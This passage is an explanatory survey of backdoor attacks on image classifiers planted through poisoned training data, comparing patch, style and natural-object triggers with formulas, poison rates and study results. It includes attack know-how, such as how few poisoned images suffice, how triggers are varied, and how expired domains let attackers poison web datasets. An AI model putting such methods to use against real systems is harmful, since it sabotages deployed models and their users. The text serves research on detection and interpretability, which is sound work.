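# Patch, style and natural-feature backdoors in image classifiers trained on poisoned data

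## How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule: when a picture contains a particular feature, called the trigger, the classifier gives a wrong answer that someone chose in advance. On other pictures it works as usual. Many papers call a backdoor a trojan. The most common way to plant one is data poisoning, which means altering some of the training examples. Researchers have planted backdoors in a single network to compare three kinds of trigger: a small picture pasted into the image, a change to the whole image's artistic style, and an ordinary object already in the photograph.

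### Why a few altered examples are enough

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters that takes an image and returns one class from a fixed list. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), one of the two papers that introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks, describes how classifiers are ordinarily trained. A developer collects images with correct labels, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's answers are from the labels. The developer then tests the network on labelled images that were not used in training. This procedure doesn't specify which features of an image the network should use. Using any feature that helps predict the label lowers the loss, whether or not a person would think it relevant.

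A backdoor attack exploits this freedom. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, including birds, horses and frogs. An attacker picks 75 pictures at random, puts a small black-and-white pattern in one corner of each, and labels them all "bird". Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the *BadNets* attack on this set and found that 75 altered pictures were enough to plant the backdoor.

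Their explanation is that the network has no other easy way to match the altered pictures to their labels. A horse labelled "bird" looks like the thousands of horses labelled "horse", so its other visible features point to "horse". The corner pattern is the one feature that the altered pictures share and the rest lack. These pictures also influence training more than their number would suggest, because the usual method (stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after each small batch of examples) responds more strongly to examples that the network still gets wrong. A network with enough parameters could instead memorise the 75 pictures one by one, but memorisation alone would not explain why the pattern also works on new images.

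The rest of the network's behaviour stays intact because ordinary pictures do not contain the trigger, so the new rule almost never conflicts with what the network has otherwise learned. Gu and colleagues compare the backdoored network to two networks side by side, one that classifies the picture and one that only looks for the trigger, with a final step in which the second can override the first. The attacker cannot add a second network because the user usually fixes the architecture, so training on poisoned data has to find parameters that do both jobs in one network.

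Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, give some direct evidence that a trained network's response to the trigger can be separated from its classification of ordinary pictures. They ran pairs of pictures, with and without the trigger, through poisoned vision transformers (a newer type of image network). The average difference in internal activity gave a single direction in the network's internal space. They then edited the network's weights so that no layer could write along that direction. Over 33 models, the share of triggered pictures assigned to the attacker's class fell from 97.7% to 6.7% on average, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. One attack, which blends a faint picture over the whole image, survived the edit on one dataset. The method requires knowing the trigger beforehand, and the experiment covered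 neither artistic styles nor natural objects, so the results support the idea of a separate rule for some backdoors but don't prove it for all.

Too much poisoning can also harm accuracy on images without the trigger. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on every training picture of the target class, the network relied entirely on the trigger to recognize that class and misclassified the whole class when the trigger was absent.

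### The terms of measurement

An image *x* has true class *y*, and *f* is the trained classifier. A poisoned example is an image *x′* = *T*(*x*) with the label *y_t*, where *T* applies the trigger and *y_t* is the target class, the wrong class that the attacker wants *f* to predict. If *x* is a photograph of a wallet, *T* might paste a green star onto it and *y_t* might be "orangutan". When the trigger is a natural object, *T* leaves the image unchanged. The attacker only has to find photographs that already contain the object and change their labels to *y_t*.

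The poison rate is the number of altered examples divided by the size of the training set. In the CIFAR-10 case it is 75/50,000, or 0.15%. Some papers divide by the size of the target class instead. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training pictures, so the same 75 pictures give a rate of 1.5%. In a large dataset, even a small rate can mean many altered pictures. ImageNet, the set used for the main comparison of triggers, has about one million images in 1,000 classes, according to *What Do You See?* (2020), so a poison rate of 0.15% would mean about 1,500 pictures, more than an average class contains.

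Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the classifier gets right. A classifier that gets 760 out of 1,000 such images right has a clean accuracy of 76%.

The attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that go to the target class. Turner and colleagues leave out images that belonged to the target class anyway:

attack success rate = Pr[ *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *y_t* | *y* ≠ *y_t* ]

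Suppose that 10 of 1,000 test images show the target class. The tester sets them aside and applies the trigger to the other 990. If the model assigns 891 of those to the target class, the attack success rate is 90%. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), instead includes all test images in its formula. On a test set with ten equal classes, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would then score 10%, because it labels the target-class images correctly. With 1,000 equal classes, this error is a negligible 0.1 percentage points.

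### Changed labels and clean labels

The attack described so far changes labels and is known as a dirty-label attack. Its weakness is that a person who looks at a poisoned example can see that the label is wrong. Turner and colleagues showed that finding such examples might take little effort. They poisoned 100 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted examples, and ranked the full training set by how poorly each label matched that classifier's output. The 300 worst matches included about 20 of the poisoned pictures, many of them plainly mislabelled. A reviewer who sees a few horses labelled as birds, all with the same mark in the corner, can detect the attack.

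A clean-label attack avoids this by altering only the images and leaving every label correct. Simply adding the trigger to pictures of the target class hardly works. Even when Turner and colleagues added it to a quarter of the target class's pictures, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. This is because a bird labeled "bird" is easy to classify, so the network gains little by also learning the trigger.

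The attacker has to make the pictures hard to classify without making them look wrong. Turner and colleagues did this in two ways. One used a generative network to shift a picture slightly towards another class. The other, which worked better, made small changes to the pixels, computed to mislead a separately trained classifier. With the second method and only 75 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time on half of the classes. Throughout training, the loss on the poisoned pictures stayed low when the trigger was present and high when they removed it, as one would expect if the network had learned the trigger instead of the picture's contents.

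*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes clean-label attacks as generally less effective, with higher poison rates and lower success. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also says they typically need more poisoned samples, but calls the scenario more realistic. However, *Narcissus* (2022) reports a clean-label attack that altered 0.05% of the training set and whose attacker needed only some representative examples of the target class.

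In the main comparison, the pasted picture, the artistic style and the natural object all rely on changed labels. The natural object has no simple alternative, since changing the label is the only poisoning involved. Using changed labels for all three triggers makes them comparable, because the network learns each one for the same reason. However, the results may not apply to attackers who cannot change the labels.

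### Who could plant a backdoor

The attacker may be someone who contributes data. In the other founding paper, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knows neither the network nor the rest of the training set and can add only a few examples. They considered a face recognition system that controls access to a building, with a member of the data collection team as the attacker. About 50 poisoned samples among some 600,000, a poison rate of less than 0.01%, gave an attack success rate above 90%. This result should not be taken as typical, since the attack success rate was only about 40–70% for some of the vision transformers studied by Karayalçin and colleagues, even with a poison rate of 1%. The amount of poison needed depends on the network, the data and the trigger.

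Such a contributor need not be an insider. Many very large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) points out that when a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures from it. On the day one dataset was released, expired domains that hosted 0.1% of its images were for sale for a total of under $1,000. The buyer cannot edit the captions but is not limited to clean-label attacks. Replacing a picture captioned "orangutan" with one of a wallet that bears a green star, for example, creates a mislabelled example.

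The other possible attacker supplies the model. Gu and colleagues considered a user who pays an outside firm to train a network, or who downloads a trained one and adapts it. This attacker has far more access and can add and relabel poisoned examples at will, change the training algorithm's settings, or write the parameters by hand. The user tests the delivered network on private images and rejects it if accuracy falls below a threshold. A backdoored network passes because those images do not contain the trigger. In Gu and colleagues' street-sign experiment, a sticker on a stop sign set off the backdoor, but accuracy on clean images dropped by less than one percentage point.

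Both attackers also need the trigger to appear in the finished system's input. NIST therefore lists control over test data, alongside control over training data, among the capabilities that a backdoor attack requires. Someone has to edit an image to paste in a picture or change its style, but a natural object can appear in a photograph without anyone putting it there.

### Universal and class-conditional triggers

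A universal trigger is meant to work on images of any class. A class-conditional trigger is meant to work only on images of one class, the source class: the green star turns wallets into orangutans but should leave a starred teapot a teapot. For a class-conditional trigger, the attack success rate counts only test images of the source class. (Security papers tend to speak of source-agnostic and source-specific attacks.)

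To make the network label starred wallets as orangutans without affecting other starred pictures, the attacker needs two kinds of poisoned example. The first is a wallet with a star added and its label changed to "orangutan". If these were the only starred pictures in the training set, the network could fit them all by learning that any star means "orangutan". So for each one, the attacker also adds the same star to a picture from another class and keeps that picture's correct label. The star alone then predicts the wrong label for half of the starred pictures, so the network has to learn the combination of star and wallet to fit them all with one rule.

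The literature calls these counterexamples cover samples. In *Demon in the Variant* (2019), 2% of the training data were relabelled source-class images with the trigger, and 0.1% were cover samples. The trigger then worked on 97% of source-class images, but also on 12.1% of images from other classes. More cover samples should reduce that second figure, but *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) explains that too many weaken the link between the trigger and the target class, so the success rate on the source class falls as well. Cover samples also make more work for the attacker, who has to add altered images from outside the source class.

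### One network with sixteen backdoors

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) put all three kinds of trigger into one network to test interpretability tools, which are methods meant to show people what a network responds to. Such tests usually fail because nobody knows the right answer, but planting a backdoor gives researchers a known answer to check the tools against. People had to be able to recognise the triggers, so the researchers chose visible and familiar things, whereas a real attacker would often prefer something nobody notices.

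Casper and colleagues started from a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, and fine-tuned it for two epochs (passes through the training set) on ImageNet data containing poisoned examples. They drew the target classes, and source classes where needed, at random from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They published twelve backdoors, four each with pasted pictures, styles and natural objects as triggers. Two of the pasted-picture backdoors and two of the style backdoors were class-conditional (Casper and colleagues write "class universal"), with one counterexample for every relabelled source-class image. The other eight were universal. The network also contained four secret backdoors, used as the challenge in a public competition. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) later disclosed them in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. All four were universal and had natural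 objects as triggers.

This study is useful for comparing triggers mainly because every backdoor shares the same architecture, data and fine-tuning, so none of these can explain a difference between one kind and another. Its scale is also relatively uncommon. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% ran their tests on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet.

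The drawback is that the comparison uses one network and only a few backdoors of each kind. Choosing classes at random keeps the researchers from picking convenient ones, but it does not make all classes equally easy to reach. With four draws per kind, an unlucky pairing can noticeably shift an average. Because none of the natural-object triggers are class-conditional, only universal triggers can be compared fairly across all three kinds.

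After the fine-tuning, clean accuracy was 2.9 percentage points lower, or 29 more mistakes in every 1,000 ordinary photographs. This drop is the combined effect of all the backdoors and the extra training, so it can't be divided among the three kinds of backdoor. It is larger than the loss Gu and colleagues saw with their street signs, and a customer with a strict accuracy threshold might have rejected the network.

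## Patch triggers

A green star pasted onto a photograph of a wallet is a patch trigger: a small picture that covers part of an image and leaves the rest alone. The usual way to write it is

*x′* = (1 − *m*) ⊙ *x* + *m* ⊙ *δ*

As before, *x* is the original image and *x′* the altered one. The mask *m* is a grid with one number for each pixel, 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. The grid *δ* contains the patch, and ⊙ means multiplying two grids pixel by pixel. The altered image takes its pixels from *δ* where *m* is 1 and from *x* everywhere else.

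Suppose the image is a 3 × 3 grid of greys, from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the attacker pastes a 2 × 2 chequerboard into the bottom right corner:

```
     x                m              δ                x′
 50   60   70      0  0  0       0    0    0      50   60   70
 80   90  100      0  1  1       0  255    0      80  255    0
110  120  130      0  1  1       0    0  255     110    0  255
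```

The centre pixel becomes (1 − 1) × 90 + 1 × 255 = 255, and the pixel to its left stays at (1 − 0) × 80 + 0 × 0 = 80. A colour image has three numbers for each pixel, and the same mask applies to all three. The mask can also contain fractions. If *m* = 0.2 in the bottom right corner, the pixel there becomes 0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 255 = 155, which is the original grey with a faint white overlay.

As a definition, the formula alone is too loose. If *m* is 1 everywhere and *δ* can be any picture, it describes every possible alteration, including swapping the whole photograph for another one. For a trigger to count as a patch, the mask should cover only a small part of the image, and *δ* should not depend on *x*: the attacker pastes the same star onto a wallet or a teapot. (Notation varies. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, a platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences,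 put the 1s at the pixels that stay.)

### The first patches

In 2017, Gu and colleagues started with handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and another was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They checked that this corner is always dark in ordinary images, so no normal digit could set off the backdoor. Then they added poisoned copies of training images and retrained the network. They tried all 90 ways of making the network read one digit as another with the single pixel. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of the triggered images and raised the error on clean digits by at most 0.17 percentage points. They noted that a poison rate of only 10% was enough, though the later CIFAR-10 attack used just 0.15%.

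Their second experiment used 8,612 images of American traffic signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. The researchers scaled each sticker in proportion to the sign but couldn't tilt it to match the sign's angle, which the data did not include. The networks labelled stop signs as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time with the square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. Average clean accuracy barely changed with the square and the flower, but it fell from 90.0% to 87.1% with the bomb, mainly because the network recognised fewer ordinary speed-limit signs.

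Gu and colleagues also looked inside the networks and found that some filters in the first layer of the digit networks, which responds to simple local patterns, seemed to recognise only the trigger. They found no such filters in the sign networks, where the neurons that became active only when the sticker was present were in the last convolutional layer. They suggest that because the signs, and therefore the stickers, appeared at many sizes and angles, the network may have had to build up a sticker detector from simpler features over several layers. If this is right, a network can learn a patch as a fixed set of pixel values when the attacker always pastes it the same way, but has to learn it as something more like an object when its appearance varies.

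### The 2023 recipe

Casper and colleagues put much more effort into varying their patches. Each patch measured 64 × 64 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, or about 8% of its area. For each backdoor, they poisoned one in every 3,000 training images. A smiley emoji triggered the label "bullfrog" and a clownfish triggered "albatross", whatever else was in the picture. The two class-conditional patches were the green star, which worked on images of wallets, and a strawberry, which caused red wolves to be classified as geese.

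If every poisoned image had contained an identical smiley in the same place, the network could have learned the backdoor by detecting a few pixels of one exact yellow near one corner, without learning anything about smileys. That wouldn't matter to an attacker, but it would have spoiled the test of interpretability tools, because a tool that correctly revealed the rule about yellow pixels would have been scored as a failure.

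Four steps make such shortcuts less useful to the network:

- Colour jitter shifts the patch's colours at random, so the network can't rely on one exact shade.
- Random noise on each pixel means that no exact combination of pixel values recurs from one poisoned image to the next.
- A random position stops the network from learning to check one fixed part of the image.
- Blurred edges hide the border of the pasted square. Without the blur, the network could learn to look for sharp, straight edges and ignore the picture inside them.

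Casper and colleagues give a reason only for the blur, but the other three steps plausibly serve the same purpose. In the formula, the random position changes *m* from image to image, the jitter and the noise change *δ*, and the blur makes *m* fall gradually from 1 to 0 towards the edge of the patch. A "smiley patch" is therefore a set of slightly different masks and pictures.

Networks can learn a shortcut instead of the intended trigger. *WaNet* (2021) introduced a trigger that slightly bends the whole image. At first, networks trained on it had high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate, but they had learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the bending. According to the supplementary material of *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the attacker in the published version also controls the training process to ensure that only the chosen bend activates the backdoor.

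Varying a patch can't separate features that always occur together. After all four steps, a smiley is still a round shape with two dark eyes and a mouth, and the network might use only one of these. So the recipe makes it more likely that the network responds to what a person would call a smiley, but doesn't guarantee it.

### Polygons that work in one place or one colour

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, used simpler patches but sometimes set stricter conditions for them. The programme began in 2020 to develop ways to detect backdoors, and its test team trained 19,264 models of many kinds, about half of them with backdoors. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the team made images for the early image-classification rounds by combining a background, such as a street scene,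 with an object, such as a traffic sign, and putting a coloured polygon on the object or in the background.

Some polygon triggers were universal. Others were class-conditional, and their training data included correctly labelled counterexamples from other classes. A model could contain up to four triggers, and two of them could share a source class. For example, a red polygon might make the model classify class 2 images as class 3, while a blue one might make it classify them as class 4. Four was a practical limit because more triggers could cause more accidental misclassifications.

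Other polygons depended on place or colour. One might work only at the bottom left of the traffic sign, so the right *δ* had no effect with the wrong *m*. Another might work only when it was red, so the right *m* had no effect with the wrong *δ*. The 2023 recipe, in contrast, varied position and colour so that the network would ignore them. Dependence on place or colour also makes the backdoor harder to find by trial and error, since someone who guesses the right shape can still put it in the wrong place and see a normal answer.

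Later, in rounds where models had to locate objects as well as name them, the team gave the polygons textures to make them harder to reconstruct. In one image the trigger sat in the middle of a roundabout, where it could pass for a piece of public art. (TrojAI also used colour filters over the whole image, which are closer to style triggers.)

### Blends, warps and triggers that differ for each image

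A blended trigger covers the whole image faintly. Chen and colleagues mixed a cartoon of Hello Kitty, or a pattern of random noise, into photographs of faces:

*x′* = *α* · *k* + (1 − *α*) · *x*

Here *k* is the pattern and *α* is its strength. This is the mask formula with *m* = *α* at every pixel, so a blend meets the condition that the pattern is the same for every image, but not that it covers a small area. The attacker can use a low *α* in the training data, where someone might notice the pattern, and a higher *α* later to raise the success rate. Random noise can have a higher *α* than the cartoon before people notice it.

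The drawback is that the attacker has to change every pixel of the test image, which is difficult if the image comes straight from a camera at a door. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried pasting glasses onto the faces. The frames and lenses replaced the pixels beneath them and left the rest of the face unchanged, so this is an ordinary patch. They then combined the two methods by putting faint glasses (*α* = 0.2) into the training images and using fully opaque ones at test time. The poisoned photographs look almost normal, and the attacker can trigger the backdoor by wearing a real pair of glasses.

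Patches and blends differ in degree, since a patch can also be partly transparent. A patch's transparency affects attack success more than its size does, at least on small images. When Pang and colleagues enlarged a patch from 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels, the success rates of most attacks rose by less than 10%. In their tests with a 3 × 3 patch, most attacks became much less successful once transparency passed 0.6.

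The trigger in *WaNet* is even less like a patch. It is a small, smooth warp of the image, which people are bad at noticing. Each new pixel value comes from nearby pixels of the same photograph, so no picture *δ* is pasted in. A warp can still be written in the mask formula by setting *m* to 1 everywhere and letting *δ* be the warped photograph, but then *δ* is different for every image.

Some triggers are designed to differ from image to image. Wu and colleagues describe one attack in which an autoencoder, a network that encodes an image and rebuilds it, hides a short string of text in each photograph. The string can stay the same, but the pixel changes that carry it depend on the photograph. In another attack, the attacker trains the classifier together with a second network that generates a unique trigger for each test image, which someone who can only contribute data couldn't do. Detectors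 built on the mask formula search for a single *m* and *δ*, and neither attack has one.

### Borderline cases

The formula does not quite fit a sticker on a real object, because the photograph is unedited and has no original *x* or mask. The light, the angle and the camera determine what the sticker looks like. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and their network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a backdoor learned from pasted squares can respond to a real one, but not how often it does.

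The Post-it resembles a natural-feature trigger because the test photograph is unedited in both cases. The two types can sensibly be distinguished by how the training data was poisoned. Gu and colleagues pasted squares into the training images, so their trigger is a patch even when a real note activates it. If they had instead collected photographs of signs that already had notes on them and changed only the labels, the same yellow note would be a natural-feature trigger.

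A single changed pixel fits the formula, with one 1 in the mask. Pang and colleagues found that one opaque pixel was often enough for an attack success rate above 95%. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, whose images have 32 × 32 pixels, so the trigger covered about 0.1% of the image. But no one could recognise a single pixel as a picture of anything, so it would be useless for testing whether people can identify a trigger. It would probably not work with the 2023 recipe either, because a bright dot at a random position in a photograph looks like any small reflection.

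The mask can also consist of disconnected pixels. Pang and colleagues also compared nine pixels in a 3 × 3 square with nine pixels scattered at random. With mostly transparent pixels, the basic *BadNets* attack succeeded 72.4% of the time using the square and 97.6% using the scattered pixels. The researchers suggest that removing the constraint on position gives the attack more options. The square patches used in most research are therefore a convention, and not always the best choice for an attacker.

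### Why research settled on patches

Pasting a patch into an image takes a few lines of code and no extra network, whereas a style trigger requires style transfer and a natural-feature trigger requires a search for suitable photographs. Patches are also easy to vary one property at a time. In a separate 2023 study, Abad and colleagues varied the trigger's size, position and colour as well as the poison rate, and considered that this covered most of the backdoor settings used in research.

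The most important advantage for testing defences is that the researcher knows exactly where the trigger is. If a tool produces its own guess at the mask, a program can compare the two. Pang and colleagues do this with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number of pixels in at least one:

similarity = |true mask ∩ recovered mask| / |true mask ∪ recovered mask|

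If the true patch has nine pixels and the tool also marks nine, six of them correctly, the score is 6/12, or 0.5. No person has to judge the result. The same score would mean little for a style trigger, which changes the whole image. For a natural-feature trigger, such as a fork in a photograph, someone would first have to outline the object. Casper and colleagues also compared highlighted areas with the known outline of a patch when they tested saliency methods.

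This convenience has led to some very simple test cases. The default patch in Wu and colleagues' benchmark is a white 3 × 3 pixel square, always in the bottom right corner. They found that larger squares make the attack stronger but are easier for defences to find. The default square covers less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, against 8% for the 2023 patches. Because the default square's colour and position never change, a network can learn it through the shortcuts that Casper and colleagues tried to block. A defence that finds it may therefore still miss a smiley that moves and changes colour.

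## Style triggers

A style trigger changes the colours and textures of a whole image but leaves its objects recognisable. If an attacker restyles a photograph of a piggy bank after a picture of jellybeans, the pig keeps its outline, but both the pig and the wall behind it take on the look of the jellybeans. The mask formula for patches isn't useful here, because *m* would be 1 everywhere and *δ* would be a different picture for every photograph. The altered images share the procedure that made them, neural style transfer.

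### Content and style as numbers

*Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2016) starts from VGG, a convolutional network already trained to recognise objects. Each layer applies a set of filters to the image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each position. A layer with *N* channels and *M* positions turns an image into a table *F* with *N* rows and *M* columns, where *F_ik* is the response of channel *i* at position *k*.

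The content of an image is this table itself. If *F* comes from the original photograph *x* and *F′* from the new image *x′*, the content loss is

*L_content* = ½ Σ_*ik* (*F′_ik* − *F_ik*)²

The content loss is small when the generated image shows the same things in the same places as the photograph. Gatys and colleagues computed it in one of the network's higher layers, which preserves the objects and their arrangement but not the exact pixels. With this layer, the edges and colours of the photograph changed to fit the painting. When they used a lower layer instead, the painting's texture looked as if it had been laid over the photograph.

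Style is what remains of the table when the positions no longer matter. For each pair of channels, multiply their responses at every position and add up the products:

*G_ij* = Σ_*k* *F_ik* *F_jk*

The result is the *N* × *N* Gram matrix. Gatys and colleagues call its entries correlations, although their formula, unlike the statistical one, doesn't subtract the averages.

Suppose that the reference picture shows wood grain and the layer has only two channels and four positions. One channel responds to brown and the other to vertical lines. (Real channels rarely have such tidy meanings.)

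```
position            1   2   3   4
brown               2   0   1   0
vertical lines      1   0   3   0

brown × brown       2×2 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 0×0  =  5
lines × lines       1×1 + 0×0 + 3×3 + 0×0  = 10
brown × lines       2×1 + 0×0 + 1×3 + 0×0  =  5

Gram matrix         5    5
                    5   10
```

The off-diagonal entries are 5 because brown and vertical lines occur together. If the four positions swap places, so that the rows become 0 1 0 2 and 0 3 0 1, the Gram matrix stays the same because the same products are added in a different order. The content loss between the two tables is 15. If the brown row stays at 2 0 1 0 and only the lines row changes to 0 3 0 1, the picture has as much brown and as many lines as before, but never in the same place. The off-diagonal entries then fall to 0, so the style changes.

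To measure such a change, let *G′* be the Gram matrix of the new image and *A* that of the reference picture. The style loss in layer *l* is

*E_l* = 1/(4*N*²*M*²) Σ_*ij* (*G′_ij* − *A_ij*)²

In the example, two entries differ by 5, so *E_l* = (25 + 25)/(4 × 4 × 16), or about 0.2. Gatys and colleagues averaged this loss over five layers, from the first to near the last, to capture both fine and coarse patterns. The quantity to minimise is a weighted sum:

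*L_total* = *α* *L_content* + *β* *L_style*

The network's parameters stay fixed while the algorithm adjusts the pixels of *x′*. It starts from random noise or from the photograph, and changes the pixels step by step to match both the photograph's content and the reference picture's style. Usually no image matches both perfectly, so the result depends on the ratio *α*/*β*. At 1/10,000, the image showed the painting's texture and hardly any of the photograph. At 1/10, it showed the photograph with only a little of the style. An image of about 512 × 512 pixels could take up to an hour to produce on the hardware used in the experiments.

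Gatys and colleagues admit that nobody has defined exactly what an image's style is. It could include brush strokes, colours and characteristic shapes. They point out that an image can't look like van Gogh's *Starry Night* without something that resembles the stars. A style trigger therefore depends on the reference picture and on the algorithm, its layers and its weights.

### Four styles in one network

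To make a backdoor out of this, the attacker picks a reference picture, restyles a small share of the training images after it and changes their labels to the target class. At test time, the attacker restyles an image in the same way. Casper and colleagues did this for one in every 3,000 images, which comes to a few hundred pictures per style. They used four reference pictures:

| Reference picture | Works on | Target class |
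|---|---|---|
| Jaguar | any image | vizsla (a breed of dog) |
| Elephant skin | any image | ice cream |
| Jellybeans | piggy banks | ruler |
| Wood grain | ladles | capuchin (a monkey) |

The jellybean and wood-grain triggers are class-conditional, so their training data also included restyled counterexamples with correct labels. All four backdoors worked on most test images, and none of the tools the researchers tried helped people recognise the styles.

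The poisoned pictures for one style all have Gram matrices close to those of the reference picture, but they share no fixed set of pixels. Casper and colleagues had to move and distort their patches to stop the network from memorising exact pixel values. Style triggers vary without this extra step because applying a style changes each photograph differently.

A classifier could also learn to rely on colour, since all the wood-grain pictures probably have similar colours and Casper and colleagues describe random colour changes only for their patches. Or it could learn to detect the faint noise that style transfer can leave in an image, which Gatys and colleagues say seems to resemble the filters of the network that produced it. In the 2023 network, this noise alone would not be enough to determine the target class, because images made by the same procedure lead to four different classes, but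 noise combined with an average colour might be.

### Do networks learn textures more easily?

Any feature that the poisoned images share and the other images lack can become a trigger, so a network can learn a style trigger without favouring texture. However, there is evidence that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet do favour texture, which could make styles particularly easy to learn.

The best-known experiment is by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used the method of Gatys and colleagues to make 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and had people and networks classify them. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, while those of a ResNet-50, the architecture that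 Casper and colleagues later used, matched the texture 77.9% of the time. The ResNet-50 classified both the cat with elephant skin and a close-up of elephant skin alone as an Indian elephant.

Texture also seems to be enough to classify much of ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple linear classifier, given only a network's Gram matrices, was almost as accurate as the network itself. They also tested networks that processed images only in 9 × 9 pixel pieces and could not relate one piece to another. These networks' top five predictions included the right class for 70.0% of the photographs, compared with 92.9% for a ResNet-50.

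Applying this to backdoors is an inference. If an ordinary ResNet-50 already computes features for elephant skin and relies on them when they conflict with the shape, poisoning may only have to connect these features to a new label. The size of the trigger may also help, because a ResNet averages each channel over all positions just before its final layer. A style contributes to this average everywhere in the image, while a patch that covers 8% of the area contributes mainly where it is.

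A network that Geirhos and colleagues trained, without planting any backdoor, could be used to test directly whether texture bias makes style backdoors easy to plant. They gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time, compared with 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50. If texture bias does make style backdoors easy to plant, this network should need more poisoned pictures than the ordinary one to learn the same style.

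### The dispute over texture bias

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, question whether the original experiment measured texture bias at all. They object that its images favour texture. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the images show more texture than shape, and the supposed texture also includes colours and pieces of outline.

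Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away the fine texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shapes by cutting each photograph into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the squares. On the shuffled photographs, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%. The researchers concluded that these networks rely mostly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance.

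But shuffling squares may do more damage than smoothing. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* by estimating how much each alteration reduced the differences between 16 object categories, then comparing alterations that did similar damage. They removed texture with a blur and disturbed shape by bending the image smoothly instead of cutting it up. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from the blur, which suggests that these networks rely more on texture after all. This result depends on the measure of damage, which uses hand-designed image features and may miss information that a trained network uses. Vision transformers were generally more robust to both alterations than convolutional networks, so findings about a ResNet-50 may not apply to them.

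Jiang and colleagues distinguish between which cue a classifier follows when two cues conflict and how much ordinary recognition depends on each cue. For backdoors, this distinction is more useful than either side's verdict. They and Burgert and colleagues measured dependence on each cue. A restyled piggy bank is a case of conflict, since its outline suggests "piggy bank" and its new surface suggests "ruler". The original experiment is therefore the closer match, and its supposed flaws matter less here. The style in the attacker's pictures also covers the background and includes colours and pieces of outline.

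These extras make "texture" too narrow a word for what the network learns. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how well networks recognised the texture in such pictures with how well they recognised plain silhouettes and edges. The scores were related, which suggests that the textures contained some shape information. In their survey of 88 people, participants often disagreed about which texture a picture contained. A network with the jellybean backdoor might be responding to the overall pattern, the mix of bright colours or the outline of a single bean.

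### Photo filters

A photo filter also changes the whole image, but in a much simpler way. In its basic form, it replaces each colour with another according to a fixed rule:

*x′_p* = *g*(*x_p*)

A colour filter changes the colour *x_p* of the pixel at position *p* to *g*(*x_p*), using the same rule *g* everywhere. A colour negative, for example, turns a value of 80 into 255 − 80 = 175. Two neighbouring pixels with the same colour still match afterwards, so a filter can't add wood grain to a smooth wall. Style transfer can, because it changes each pixel based on the pixels around it. A filter also needs no trained network and takes almost no time.

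Filters were the main whole-image triggers in TrojAI, whose final report calls them "instagram-triggers". *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) describes software that could apply four filters, named Gotham, Nashville, Kelvin and Lomo. Gotham makes a picture black and white, Nashville gives it pale, slightly pink colours, and Kelvin adds a strong sepia tone. According to *TOP* (2021), the second and third rounds of the programme used five filters alongside polygon triggers. Other researchers have made their own filters, such as the colour negative and vintage-photo effect in *FreeEagle* (2023).

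Reese and colleagues consider these triggers important because many detectors search for a small region that changes the network's prediction, and neither filters nor styles have one. Filters are still easier to search for than styles because there are few popular ones. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a detector that applies each filter from a list of those in use to clean images and checks whether the predicted class changes. Styles can't be listed this way because any picture can serve as the reference.

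### Learned image translation

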